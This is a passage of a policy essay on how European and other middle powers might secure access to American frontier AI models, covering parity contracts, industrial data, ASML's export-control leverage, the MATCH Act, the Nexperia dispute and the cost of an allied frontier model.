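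Leicht also prefers companies because they could lobby for the host. A developer that had promised parity, and stood to lose computing capacity if it broke that promise, would have a motive to ask the administration for an exemption. So would Nvidia and any other American company with money in the project. Leicht's mechanism is gentler than Negele's because the host relies on American firms to protect their own investments, so nobody has to threaten to turn off a data centre.

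According to Leicht, no country has yet signed such a contract. The UAE struggled even to persuade Washington to let it import the chips. A Norwegian project began as an OpenAI venture with some elements of such a deal, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took it over. In July 2025 the UK government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that included both halves of the bargain, covering infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, but it was voluntary and did not promise parity.

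An EU country would also have to settle which users counted as part of its market, a question the UK could decide for itself. If France supplied the site, for example, the contract would have to specify whether a factory in Bavaria or a hospital in Warsaw was included.

### Whether such a contract would have held in June 2026

When Fable 5 was switched off in June, a parity contract would probably not have been breached, but its users would still have lost the model. Leicht, speaking to 80,000 Hours during the shutdown, called the episode a red herring. The model was unavailable in every market, so nobody had broken parity.

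That was true only because Anthropic could not check nationality. With a working identity check, it could have kept its American customers online and cut off everyone else, including people living next to one of its data centres. Leicht also argued that if Washington was content for any American firm to buy a model, its security worries about that model could not be very serious. On 12 June Lutnick signed an order that made this distinction between Americans and foreigners. In Leicht's defence, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, as Christakis noted.

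A contract cannot oblige an American company to break American law, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering. A host could still penalise an interruption, for example by reserving the right to give the site's electricity to another tenant if access stopped for longer than a set period. Such a clause could hardly have taken effect in the eighteen days that the controls lasted.

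The lobbying would have come too late to stop the order, since officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes. It might have helped afterwards, while Washington was deciding who should get the models back. But the companies might not have agreed on what to ask for. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also builds data centres in Europe, had itself raised concerns about Fable 5 with the administration. Foreign commitments can also do harm. Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, cited a Wired report that Anthropic had helped provoke the controls by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China.

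Fable 5 returned everywhere at the same time, so Europe got parity without trading anything for it. Mythos 5 came back first for American organisations, but an ordinary parity clause would not have covered it because it was never on general sale.

The deal would be more useful in a slower crisis, in which American companies run short of computing capacity and Washington presses them to serve American customers first. There would be time to lobby, and the developer would badly want to keep its European sites. But Kaltheuner notes that Europe loses access in just this kind of crisis in the Europe 2031 story, where American officials treat the rationing as a routine response to scarcity. She considers a guarantee worthless if it lasts only while Washington gives up nothing by honouring it. She told Jahangir that Europeans had also once expected their oil imports from Russia to rule out a conflict.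 Leicht himself regards every strategy short of building a frontier model as a hedge, and he estimates that building one would cost a group of allies about $500 billion.

### Factories, trials and industrial data

Industrial capacity matters once a model has produced an answer. A proposed drug still needs laboratory tests, clinical trials and a plant to make it. A program that controls a robot needs motors, gears and somewhere to put the robot to work. Leicht argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that as intelligence gets cheaper, these physical steps will limit progress more and so become more valuable. He names Germany and Japan as countries with the industrial capacity to benefit, and says middle powers could also offer robotics and unusual sources of data.

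He also has a strategic reason to think Washington would care. AI multiplies what an economy can already do, so the United States gains more from it if its allies contribute more industry. China has so much industry that, if the United States relied only on its own factories, American models would have to be much better than Chinese ones to make up the difference. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own economies and governments.

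Factory data is valuable because so little of it is public. A general model may be able to explain how milling machines work, but the manufacturer's records show how a particular spindle vibrates in the week before it breaks. *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that Siemens, the German engineering group, is betting heavily on AI that uses such data.

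In "Alliance Engine", a 2026 essay, Leicht argues for a version of industrial AI, though he calls it "the watchword of the world's most uninspiring AI strategies". The competition economist Cristina Caffarra quotes the essay at length to attack it (Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*). By her account, Leicht now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" by itself. He wants governments to encourage and subsidise joint ventures between European manufacturers and American AI developers, and to loosen the rules on industrial data. Each side would then depend on the other, and neither could easily take the whole gain.

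An invented example shows how that gain might be divided. Suppose a German company makes milling machines, and a model adapted to its machine records saves each customer €100,000 a year in spoiled parts and stoppages. The model costs €5,000 a year to run. The next-best model costs the same but saves only €70,000. The most the AI developer can charge depends on how much more its model saves than the next-best one, and on how much it would cost to replace the model once engineers have built it into the machines.

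| Situation | Highest price the AI developer can charge per year | Left for the machine maker and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Several equally good models, free to switch | About €5,000 | €95,000 |
| One model ahead, free to switch | €35,000 | €65,000 |
| Several equally good models, switching costs €40,000 a year | €45,000 | €55,000 |
| One model ahead, switching costs €40,000 a year | €75,000 | €25,000 |

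How the machine maker and its customers split the rest of the saving depends on whether rivals can offer the same service. If only this company has the necessary records, it can raise the price of its machines and keep much of the saving. If the developer learns enough to offer the service to rival machine makers, competition will force them all to pass most of the saving on to the factories that buy the machines. Many of those factories are in Europe, so the region could still gain even if its machine makers did badly.

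With a drug, by contrast, whoever owns the patent would take most of the profit, while the companies that run the trials or make the tablets would earn fees. They can charge well above their costs only if few others could do the work. A European plant might do essential work in producing a new cancer drug and still earn an ordinary margin, because a plant in India or South Korea could make it too. This is a weak point in Leicht's list of physical steps, because many are necessary but fewer are hard to replace. The UK has a smaller manufacturing base, so its best offer might be clinical testing backed by National Health Service records.

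### Caffarra's objections and the replies

In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra disputes that Europe needs American frontier models badly enough to accept any terms for them. She points to the open-weight models, many of them Chinese, that European companies are already adopting and that have narrowed the gap with the American leaders. If those models are good enough for a factory, the manufacturer has an alternative and should not give up much for Fable. In his debate with Kaltheuner for Jahangir, Negele replied to this kind of argument that Europe would need plenty of computing capacity even if models became interchangeable. Kaltheuner agreed that the money would then be in compute, and saw this as a reason to worry about letting American companies own it.

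Leicht imagines a trade in which each side supplies what it does best and both share the profit. Caffarra's central objection is that the profit goes to whichever side can more easily walk away. She argues that a manufacturer gives up this ability when it builds one company's model deep into its factories and runs it on that company's preferred cloud. The firm in the example above would then move from the top of the table towards the bottom.

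The usual reply is that manufacturers should stay able to switch models by holding their data in their own systems, regularly testing rival models on their own tasks, and avoiding tools that work with only one supplier. Kaltheuner, although a critic of the whole strategy, also wants policymakers to make it easy to change models. She adds that the best proprietary models come bundled with the three big American clouds, so a customer may find it easier to replace the model than the infrastructure it runs on. Switching between Anthropic and OpenAI would also not protect a company from an American order covering both. To protect itself, the company needs a model it can run without American permission, even if that model is somewhat worse.

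European buyers have some bargaining power. *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a forum essay, suggests that the single market's wealth makes it an attractive customer for AI companies that need steady revenue, and that Europe benefits from having better relations with the United States and China than they have with each other.

Caffarra also doubts that contracts can protect a manufacturer for long, because circumstances change and, in her view, long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. This goes too far, since companies routinely keep to long supply contracts when a break would hurt both sides. ASML and the optics company Zeiss have depended on each other for decades, and ASML bought 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business in 2016. But neither company has an alternative to the other, whereas an American AI developer could work with dozens of European manufacturers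 and could do without most of them. Her warning therefore applies more to a mid-sized machine maker than to Siemens.

She fears that a model built into a company would read almost everything, from production methods and trade secrets to customer contracts and profit margins, and asks why anyone should believe that this information would stay local. Supporters of integration answer that the model can run in Europe and that the contract can forbid the developer to train on what it sees. Such terms are already common in business contracts, and a breach could be costly. They protect less against what the developer's engineers learn while adapting the model to a factory. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also require an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, so using a server in Frankfurt does not remove the problem if Amazon or Microsoft runs it.

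Europe's history with online platforms is the most persuasive part of her case. European firms built businesses on American search engines and app stores, believing that the platforms needed them too. The platforms did need websites and apps, but there were two main app stores and around two million apps, so the stores could set the terms. Europe's large industrial groups are in a stronger position than app developers were, because there are few of them and their knowledge is harder to copy. Its thousands of smaller manufacturers are in a stronger position only if they bargain together.

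The American companies may also become competitors of the European companies that pay for their services, such as a robot maker that uses Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner observes that Amazon develops robotics itself, has more than a million robots in its own operations, and gives cloud credits to robotics start-ups so that they build on its services.

Governments could respond to some of this by screening foreign investment. They could stop an American developer from buying a manufacturer after learning how valuable its data was. In the EU each member state makes this decision, and Germany let the Chinese company Midea take over the robot maker KUKA. British ministers have used their powers more widely. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, a deal that involved no takeover. In principle they could also block a licence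 for industrial data. However, no government is likely to review every manufacturer's subscription to an AI model, and a company can become dependent on its supplier without any change in ownership.

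## Withholding chip-making equipment: the argument and the Dutch record

While Leicht's bargain offers American companies something they would like to have, other writers want the EU to withhold something those companies already need unless it gets compute or access to models in return. ECFR made this case before Washington had cut off any American model. It complained that the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan concentrates on policy inside the EU and pays little attention to foreign policy.

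### The case for making supply conditional

ECFR proposes that the EU build up the things other countries cannot do without and be willing to attach conditions to their supply. The EU could export lithography machines in exchange for computing capacity for European model developers. It could require American companies that want to use European factories to produce automated systems jointly. The same assets could help it secure the best foreign models and deter developers from selling Europeans a weaker version. ECFR also hopes that a known willingness to retaliate would discourage measures like the Biden administration's chip limits of January 2025, to which the EU barely reacted. It concedes that the Netherlands would bear the economic cost of using lithography in this way, and that member states might not agree to it.

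RAND's term for such a position, "strategic indispensability", comes from the study of how states use trade and finance to get their way. *Europe's Strategic Indispensability and How to Leverage It* (Weber, 2026) applies it to foreign policy in general, and to the UK as well as the EU. Weber thinks Europeans dwell on their own dependence and forget how much the United States would lose in a complete break, including a major export market and central military bases. In his main example, European governments threatened economic retaliation after President Trump implicitly threatened to take Greenland by force, and Weber believes the threat of retaliation helped deter him.

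Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the Dutch, not the United States, control the most important lever in the American technology contest with China through ASML, and that they have given up billions in Chinese sales for an ally whose reliability they now have reason to doubt. ASML has lost sales of EUV machines, which it has never been able to sell to China. But its overall business there grew while the restrictions tightened, from 14% of its sales in 2022 to 33% in 2025.

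### What ASML's machines do and who helps to make them

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The chip maker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the pattern onto it from a mask, washes away the softened parts and etches the uncovered material with chemicals, then repeats the process for the next layer of the chip. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. Its EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and make more advanced chips.

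EUV light is difficult to produce and to steer. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, striking each one twice and heating it to about 220,000°C so that it gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Two German companies are essential. Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors, which have hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick, and Trumpf supplies the laser. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, supplies the complete light source. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts the price of one machine at between $150 million and $400 million.

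ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss's European consortium merged with Intel's in 1999, while trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

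Catching up would now be very expensive. Dylan cites estimates that EUV cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. Much of the knowledge is also practical. ASML's engineers work beside the machines in customers' factories and learn some repairs only by doing them. Canon has spent years on a rival method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but nobody has yet made a stamp that keeps such tiny features through repeated use.

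### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The United States has pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China since 2018. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in Washington that winter, and in 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China before the company had shipped any. Chinese factories could still buy immersion DUV machines, which were the subject of the talks that Dylan studied. That study, a preview of a longer paper, is the best available test of whether ASML gives the Netherlands leverage.

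| Date | What happened | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of 11 types of American chip-making equipment and urges allies to follow | None directly |
| January 2023 | The US and the Netherlands reach an unpublished deal | Immersion DUV machines |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands introduces its own licence requirement | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
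| October 2023 | The US claims authority over less advanced Dutch machines meant for advanced chip production | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences it had granted for sales to China | NXT:2050i and 2100i |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts the American line as its own rule | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | The US extends its foreign direct product rule to chip-making equipment | Machines re-exported from third countries |

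The rules classify machines by how precisely they align each layer of a chip with the one below. The Dutch controls of June 2023 covered machines accurate to 1.50 nanometres or better, and the American extension added those between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres. American export rules normally apply to a foreign product only if American components exceed a certain share of its value. For these machines Washington set that share at zero, so the rules applied to any machine containing an American part.

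When the Dutch matched the rule eleven months later, ASML could again apply for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* presents this as an assertion of independence, but it was a limited one, because the Dutch regained the right to issue the licences by accepting the American view of which machines needed them.

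Parts of this record do look like leverage. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". A month earlier the United States had restricted its own equipment makers before the Dutch had agreed to follow. The restrictions hurt Lam Research most. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called them a "down payment", and a former official told Dylan they were a bet on winning Dutch agreement quickly. They also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

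The Dutch also gained time. Their controls came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 they gave ASML licences to keep shipping to China until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales doubled in a year to 29%. Even the American extension helped the Dutch government, because ministers could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act. The interviewees credited ASML with some of this, but also mentioned a small team of very capable Dutch officials and the personal attention of the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

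Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML by itself gave the Netherlands little leverage, and the details support this. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the five months were not a concession. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chip production. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after the United States learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The numbers had surprised the Dutch government too, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Without knowing how many machines ASML was exporting, the government was badly placed to ration them.

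Throughout the talks, Washington could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML. One former American official called it a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked officials why they had not used it sooner, some said they had worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. The main reason was President Biden's commitment to alliances, and several now think they should have pushed harder. None cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. The worry about redesign did give Europe a kind of influence, but it rested on what engineers might do over many years, so a Dutch minister could hardly use it in a negotiation.

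The study relies on a few weeks of interviews with a small group, and former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a free choice. The Americans interviewed had all served in one administration, which valued allies more than its successor does. The terms of the January 2023 deal are still secret, so the Dutch may have obtained something outsiders don't know about. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned at the time that the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a decision to refuse certain export applications by default.

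The dispute was also about sales to China, not access to AI. The Dutch wanted to keep selling machines there, and Washington wanted them to stop. To bargain for AI models, the Dutch would have to stop deliveries to the factories that make American companies' chips, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan. This would be much more hostile than a few months' delay over China and would hurt the United States far more, though Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first. The interviews cannot show how Washington would react to that.

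### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan draws three conditions from the case. A middle power must control something that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Losing access to it must harm the leading power more than withholding it harms the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand vertical and horizontal escalation.

| Asset | Is it hard to replace? | Would the US lose more than Europe? | Could Europe withstand retaliation? |
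|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines | Yes, for years | Possibly, but the Dutch would lose first | Doubtful |
| Zeiss's EUV mirrors | Yes, for years | Possibly, but ASML would lose first | Doubtful |
| Factory data | Only some of it | Probably not | Somewhat better, but many firms use American clouds |

ASML's machines are clearly hard to replace, but it is less clear which side would lose more if they were withheld. A long stoppage would hold back every leading AI company. At first, though, it would slow only the growth in chip production, because the machines already in factories would keep running. At the 2025 rate of 48 a year, ASML would have delivered about two EUV machines during the eighteen days of controls on Fable 5. Withdrawing maintenance would have a quicker effect. The Dutch economy would suffer sooner than the American one, because most of the €16 billion ASML spent on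 suppliers in 2024 went to the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

American retaliation is the greater difficulty. ASML makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose makes the tools that find defects on EUV wafers. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software, which allows Washington to apply the foreign direct product rule and decide where ASML may sell. Domino Theory quotes The Economist's observation that the rule covers almost every chip factory in the world, because nearly all of them use American tools that are hard to replace.

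The rule could not make ASML deliver a machine that the Dutch government had held back. Washington could use it to block ASML's sales to other customers, and could use ordinary export controls to keep Cymer's light sources in California. But then nobody would get EUV machines, including the factories that supply Nvidia. Dylan describes the likely result as "mutually assured destruction at best". Washington would therefore have good reason to retaliate in another field, where it had less to lose. The Netherlands relies on the United States for much of its defence, and Europe buys a lot of American gas. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that Europe's leverage in semiconductors will not be credible until Europe depends less on others for energy.

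Zeiss's mirrors are as hard to replace as the ASML machines they go into, but they give Germany little leverage of its own. If Berlin withheld them, it would first stop production at ASML, a Dutch company that is also a major customer of Germany's Trumpf. The retaliation would be the same as if the Dutch withheld the machines, because American chip makers would lose the same equipment. Germany could support a Dutch threat, or undermine one by refusing to share the cost.

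Washington cannot stop a German manufacturer from collecting factory data, but American developers can get similar data from factories in the United States or Japan. Refusing to share the data would also deprive European manufacturers of models trained on their own machines. A refusal might be useful in a long negotiation over a joint venture, where neither side needs a quick result. It would have been useless in an emergency like June's, because no AI company would have noticed the loss within eighteen days.

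The UK has nothing comparable to ASML, although Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, has suggested an "ASML strategy" of "occupying choke points". Arm comes closest, but its Japanese owner and large American workforce would make it hard for a British government to withstand American pressure. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj adds that, in the longer term, a government that forces a leading company into its disputes may discourage founders from setting up in the country. This matters more for British chip designers, which can move more easily than ASML.

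### American pressure on ASML in 2026

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which Dutch delegations have been lobbying against. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Biden's officials had avoided this step out of regard for the alliance.

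Its supporters argue that the existing controls leak. *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a Financial Times report that Chinese manufacturers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips. AEI calls lithography tools an "optimal choke point" for limiting China's computing power, so some in Washington already treat the Dutch monopoly as a tool of American policy. Bloomberg reported that American officials told ASML in June they were concerned that China might have obtained EUV technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement action at that time.

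The Dutch objected to the MATCH Act from the start but were slow to mention consequences. In May, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that each country was responsible for its own export controls and that he had raised this in Washington. On 15 June, three days after the Fable order, Sjoerdsma (2026) would not speculate about using any European legal instrument against the bill. Van Gerven (2026) reported on 24 June, while Fable 5 was still off, that Sjoerdsma had met Lutnick to discuss the bill. The minister responsible for ASML's exports was asking for restraint from the official who had cut off Anthropic's models.

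The language hardened in November, when Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that the cabinet would follow parliament in sending Congress a letter of concern (Nieuws.nl (2026), *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*).

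Four days later the House and the Senate published drafts of the annual defence bill, and both included the MATCH Act. According to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026), the text keeps the 150-day deadline and requires a licence for servicing equipment in Chinese factories. It exempts foreign-owned factories in China, and the rules expire after five years. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington the next day for a final attempt to stop the act. He told reporters it had a more than 90% chance of passing (Nieuws.nl, *Sjoerdsma*, 2026).

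The episode, which took place under a different administration, also supports Dylan's conclusion. Congress was ready to override Dutch export policy at a time when American AI companies needed ASML more than ever. But the episode did not test a real threat, because the Dutch never said what the countermeasures might be.

Losing its Chinese business would hurt ASML less now than it would have in 2023. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. By comparison, ASML's sales in the third quarter alone were a record €11.7 billion.

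China could retaliate as well. Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that lets Beijing take countermeasures against other countries' extraterritorial laws and list foreign organisations that help carry them out. If ASML obeys an American ban on servicing machines in China, Beijing could list it. The Dutch government would face American retaliation if it resisted Washington, but complying could provoke China.

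Sjoerdsma's objections to the bill would also make it awkward for the Netherlands to withhold machines from companies that supply chips to the United States. Sjoerdsma said that under the EU's rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, officials judge each application on its merits and national security is decisive. Under those rules, it would be hard to justify refusing TSMC a machine in response to a US restriction on an AI model. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the EU answer economic pressure with trade restrictions, would fit better, but the Netherlands cannot invoke it alone.

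### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

The Netherlands' dispute with China over Nexperia shows how quickly retaliation in a supply chain can take effect. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that car makers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He told parliament that specific actions by Nexperia's chief executive had led him to intervene (Karremans, 2025).

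Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's operations there. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The plant assembles and tests chips, many of them from wafers made in Europe, so each side depended on the other. Car makers in Europe and elsewhere soon ran short of chips. On 19 November, after China had begun to let exports resume, Karremans suspended his order, which had lasted seven weeks.

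Nexperia's Chinese arm found other sources of wafers and resumed work at Dongguan. In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to let the companies settle the dispute through talks (Wang (2026), *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). By September a Chinese court had frozen more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets (IO+ (2026), *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings*). In November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese legal claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China (Global Times (2026), *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

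This is a discouraging test of Dutch resilience. The Dutch government suspended an emergency order partly because of a shortage of some of the cheapest parts in a car. The United States could do more damage than China did, since it could also raise doubts about defence. The Dutch did not give up entirely, though, and the court is still supervising Nexperia more than a year later. Weber notes that China stopped short of letting whole industries collapse, and recommends that the EU signal in advance that it would answer such pressure with its anti-coercion law.

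The case also partly supports the argument that chokepoints give leverage. China influenced a Dutch decision by withholding parts that car makers could not replace in time, even though other companies make similar ones. EUV machines are far harder to replace than Nexperia's chips. But Beijing was ready to act and had an economy large enough to absorb the lost sales.

### A threat that no Dutch government has made

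Advocates of conditional supply can fairly reply that nobody has tried it. American officials had little reason to fear Dutch retaliation between 2022 and 2024 if the Dutch never threatened any. One of Dylan's interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would require more risk than the Dutch had been prepared to accept. The response of European governments over Greenland suggests that this may change. But in that dispute they were defending Danish territory and could threaten to use the whole EU economy. The same unity is harder to imagine over a subscription to an AI model, at least until hospitals and banks cannot work without one.

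ASML is also becoming more valuable. Dylan expects its machines to become a key bottleneck for AI as demand for compute grows, and Quell attributes the company's record quarter to that demand. When customers are queuing for machines, a delay hurts them more and ASML less, because ASML can sell a withheld machine to someone else. A Dutch government might then move some buyers down the queue without stopping production. This would be milder than an embargo and easier to reverse, though Washington could still respond with tariffs.

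However, growing demand does not help the Netherlands withstand those tariffs, and it gives other countries more reason to develop alternatives. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that restricting sales to China will only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. An unreliable supply of EUV machines could have the same effect in the United States. ASML can charge more when its machines are scarce, which would benefit the Dutch economy but would not get any European hospital access to a restricted model.

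A less drastic option would be to bargain over sales to China. Washington has wanted the Dutch to restrict these since 2018, and the Netherlands has repeatedly done so without any known access to AI in return. If the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government could offer to match the American controls within the 150-day deadline in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. This would be a weak offer, because Washington could let the deadline pass and impose the controls itself. The Dutch would be offering only their cooperation in enforcing them.

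## Building European or allied models

Hosting data centres and withholding chip-making machines would leave the models under American control. Other writers want Europe and its allies to have their own models, but disagree about how good these must be. Leicht, in *The Moonshot* (2026), estimates the cost of an allied project to match the best American developers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, would settle for a shared model slightly behind the frontier, provided it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it without its maker's continuing consent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends owning some layers of the AI supply chain and renting the others.

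### The price of an allied frontier model

Leicht wrote his essay within days of the Fable shutdown. He still prefers the access deals he proposes elsewhere, but he thinks they would fail if the best models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and nothing reliably restrained the American administration. A country would then need its own frontier model, however high the cost, which he puts at roughly $500 billion over four years. Governments would have to pay most of that in return for owning the company.

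| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Limiting political opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | $13 billion |
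| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht assumes the project needs about as much compute as one leading American laboratory already plans to build. It would serve fewer customers at first but might run more experiments. He warns against relying on the far lower cost figures that circulate for Chinese models. A final training run in 2025 may have cost only a few million dollars, but that excludes earlier experiments, later stages of training and the AI agents that write much of a laboratory's code. His own figure works out at about $50 billion per gigawatt, including a premium for inexperience.

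Some of the other items are rougher estimates. He would pay 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, which comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years, yet he budgets $10 billion for them. The $25 billion for acquisitions would buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, possibly including Mistral and Cohere. The $80 billion is for what he calls "a package of bribes", made up of cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres and compensation for people who lose out. He claims only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude.

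Spread evenly, the project would cost $125 billion a year. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the allies would spend less than a fifth as much as these five American companies. They would still spend far more than Europe does now. On 30 July the Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Leicht's project would use up that €30 billion in about three and a half months, and the UK's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in two days. Even if the EU paid the full amount, the yearly cost would be about 0.6% of its GDP. Leicht points out that governments spent hundreds of billions during Covid and the energy crisis.

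The price is also rising. Anton Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. At that rate, the project would now cost nearly $600 billion. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A fixed target of 3 million chips will therefore be smaller relative to the world's capacity by the time the chips are installed.

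Speed may be a bigger problem than money. Three million chips would be about 24 times the capacity that RAND found in Europe at the start of 2026, even if each new chip were no better than an H100. At Germany's typical pace of 42 months, building the data centres would take most of the four years. Leicht replies that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months in 2022, and he would spread the sites across several countries. He would also spend $25 billion on renting compute in the meantime, which would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for one cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

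Seven months before the shutdown, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a cheaper plan in which middle powers would pool their compute, researchers and data. It projected that by 2028 the most expensive training run would cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures are much lower than Leicht's partly because they cover one run and one cluster, while a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. The memo notes that other forecasters expected far higher costs.

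The two plans differ more on how to catch up. Abecassis and colleagues would look for new methods rather than try to match American spending in the short term. They would also specialise in reliable models, which they think regulated industries need and can't yet buy. Leicht would pursue a few such bets as a secondary effort, but he suspects that if a better method exists, an American laboratory with more computers will find it first. The example of Meta and xAI casts doubt on both plans, because the two companies have had almost unlimited resources and, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe, still struggle to keep up.

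Some of the blueprint's evidence is also out of date. It forecast five gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. Its most hopeful statistic is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes anyone who grew up elsewhere and has since moved to California, so it shows how many people the allies could try to recruit. Leicht's staff budget is a better guide to what recruiting them would cost.

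### American chips and American coding agents

An allied project would depend on the United States almost as much as Europe does today until it succeeded. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that access to computing power means access to "U.S.-produced GPUs", the processors that train AI models. Leicht thinks buying these processors would be harder than building the data centres. The US government already has the legal powers to block their sale. Leicht finds it hard to believe that an administration willing to restrict American models would let allies buy the means to build their own.

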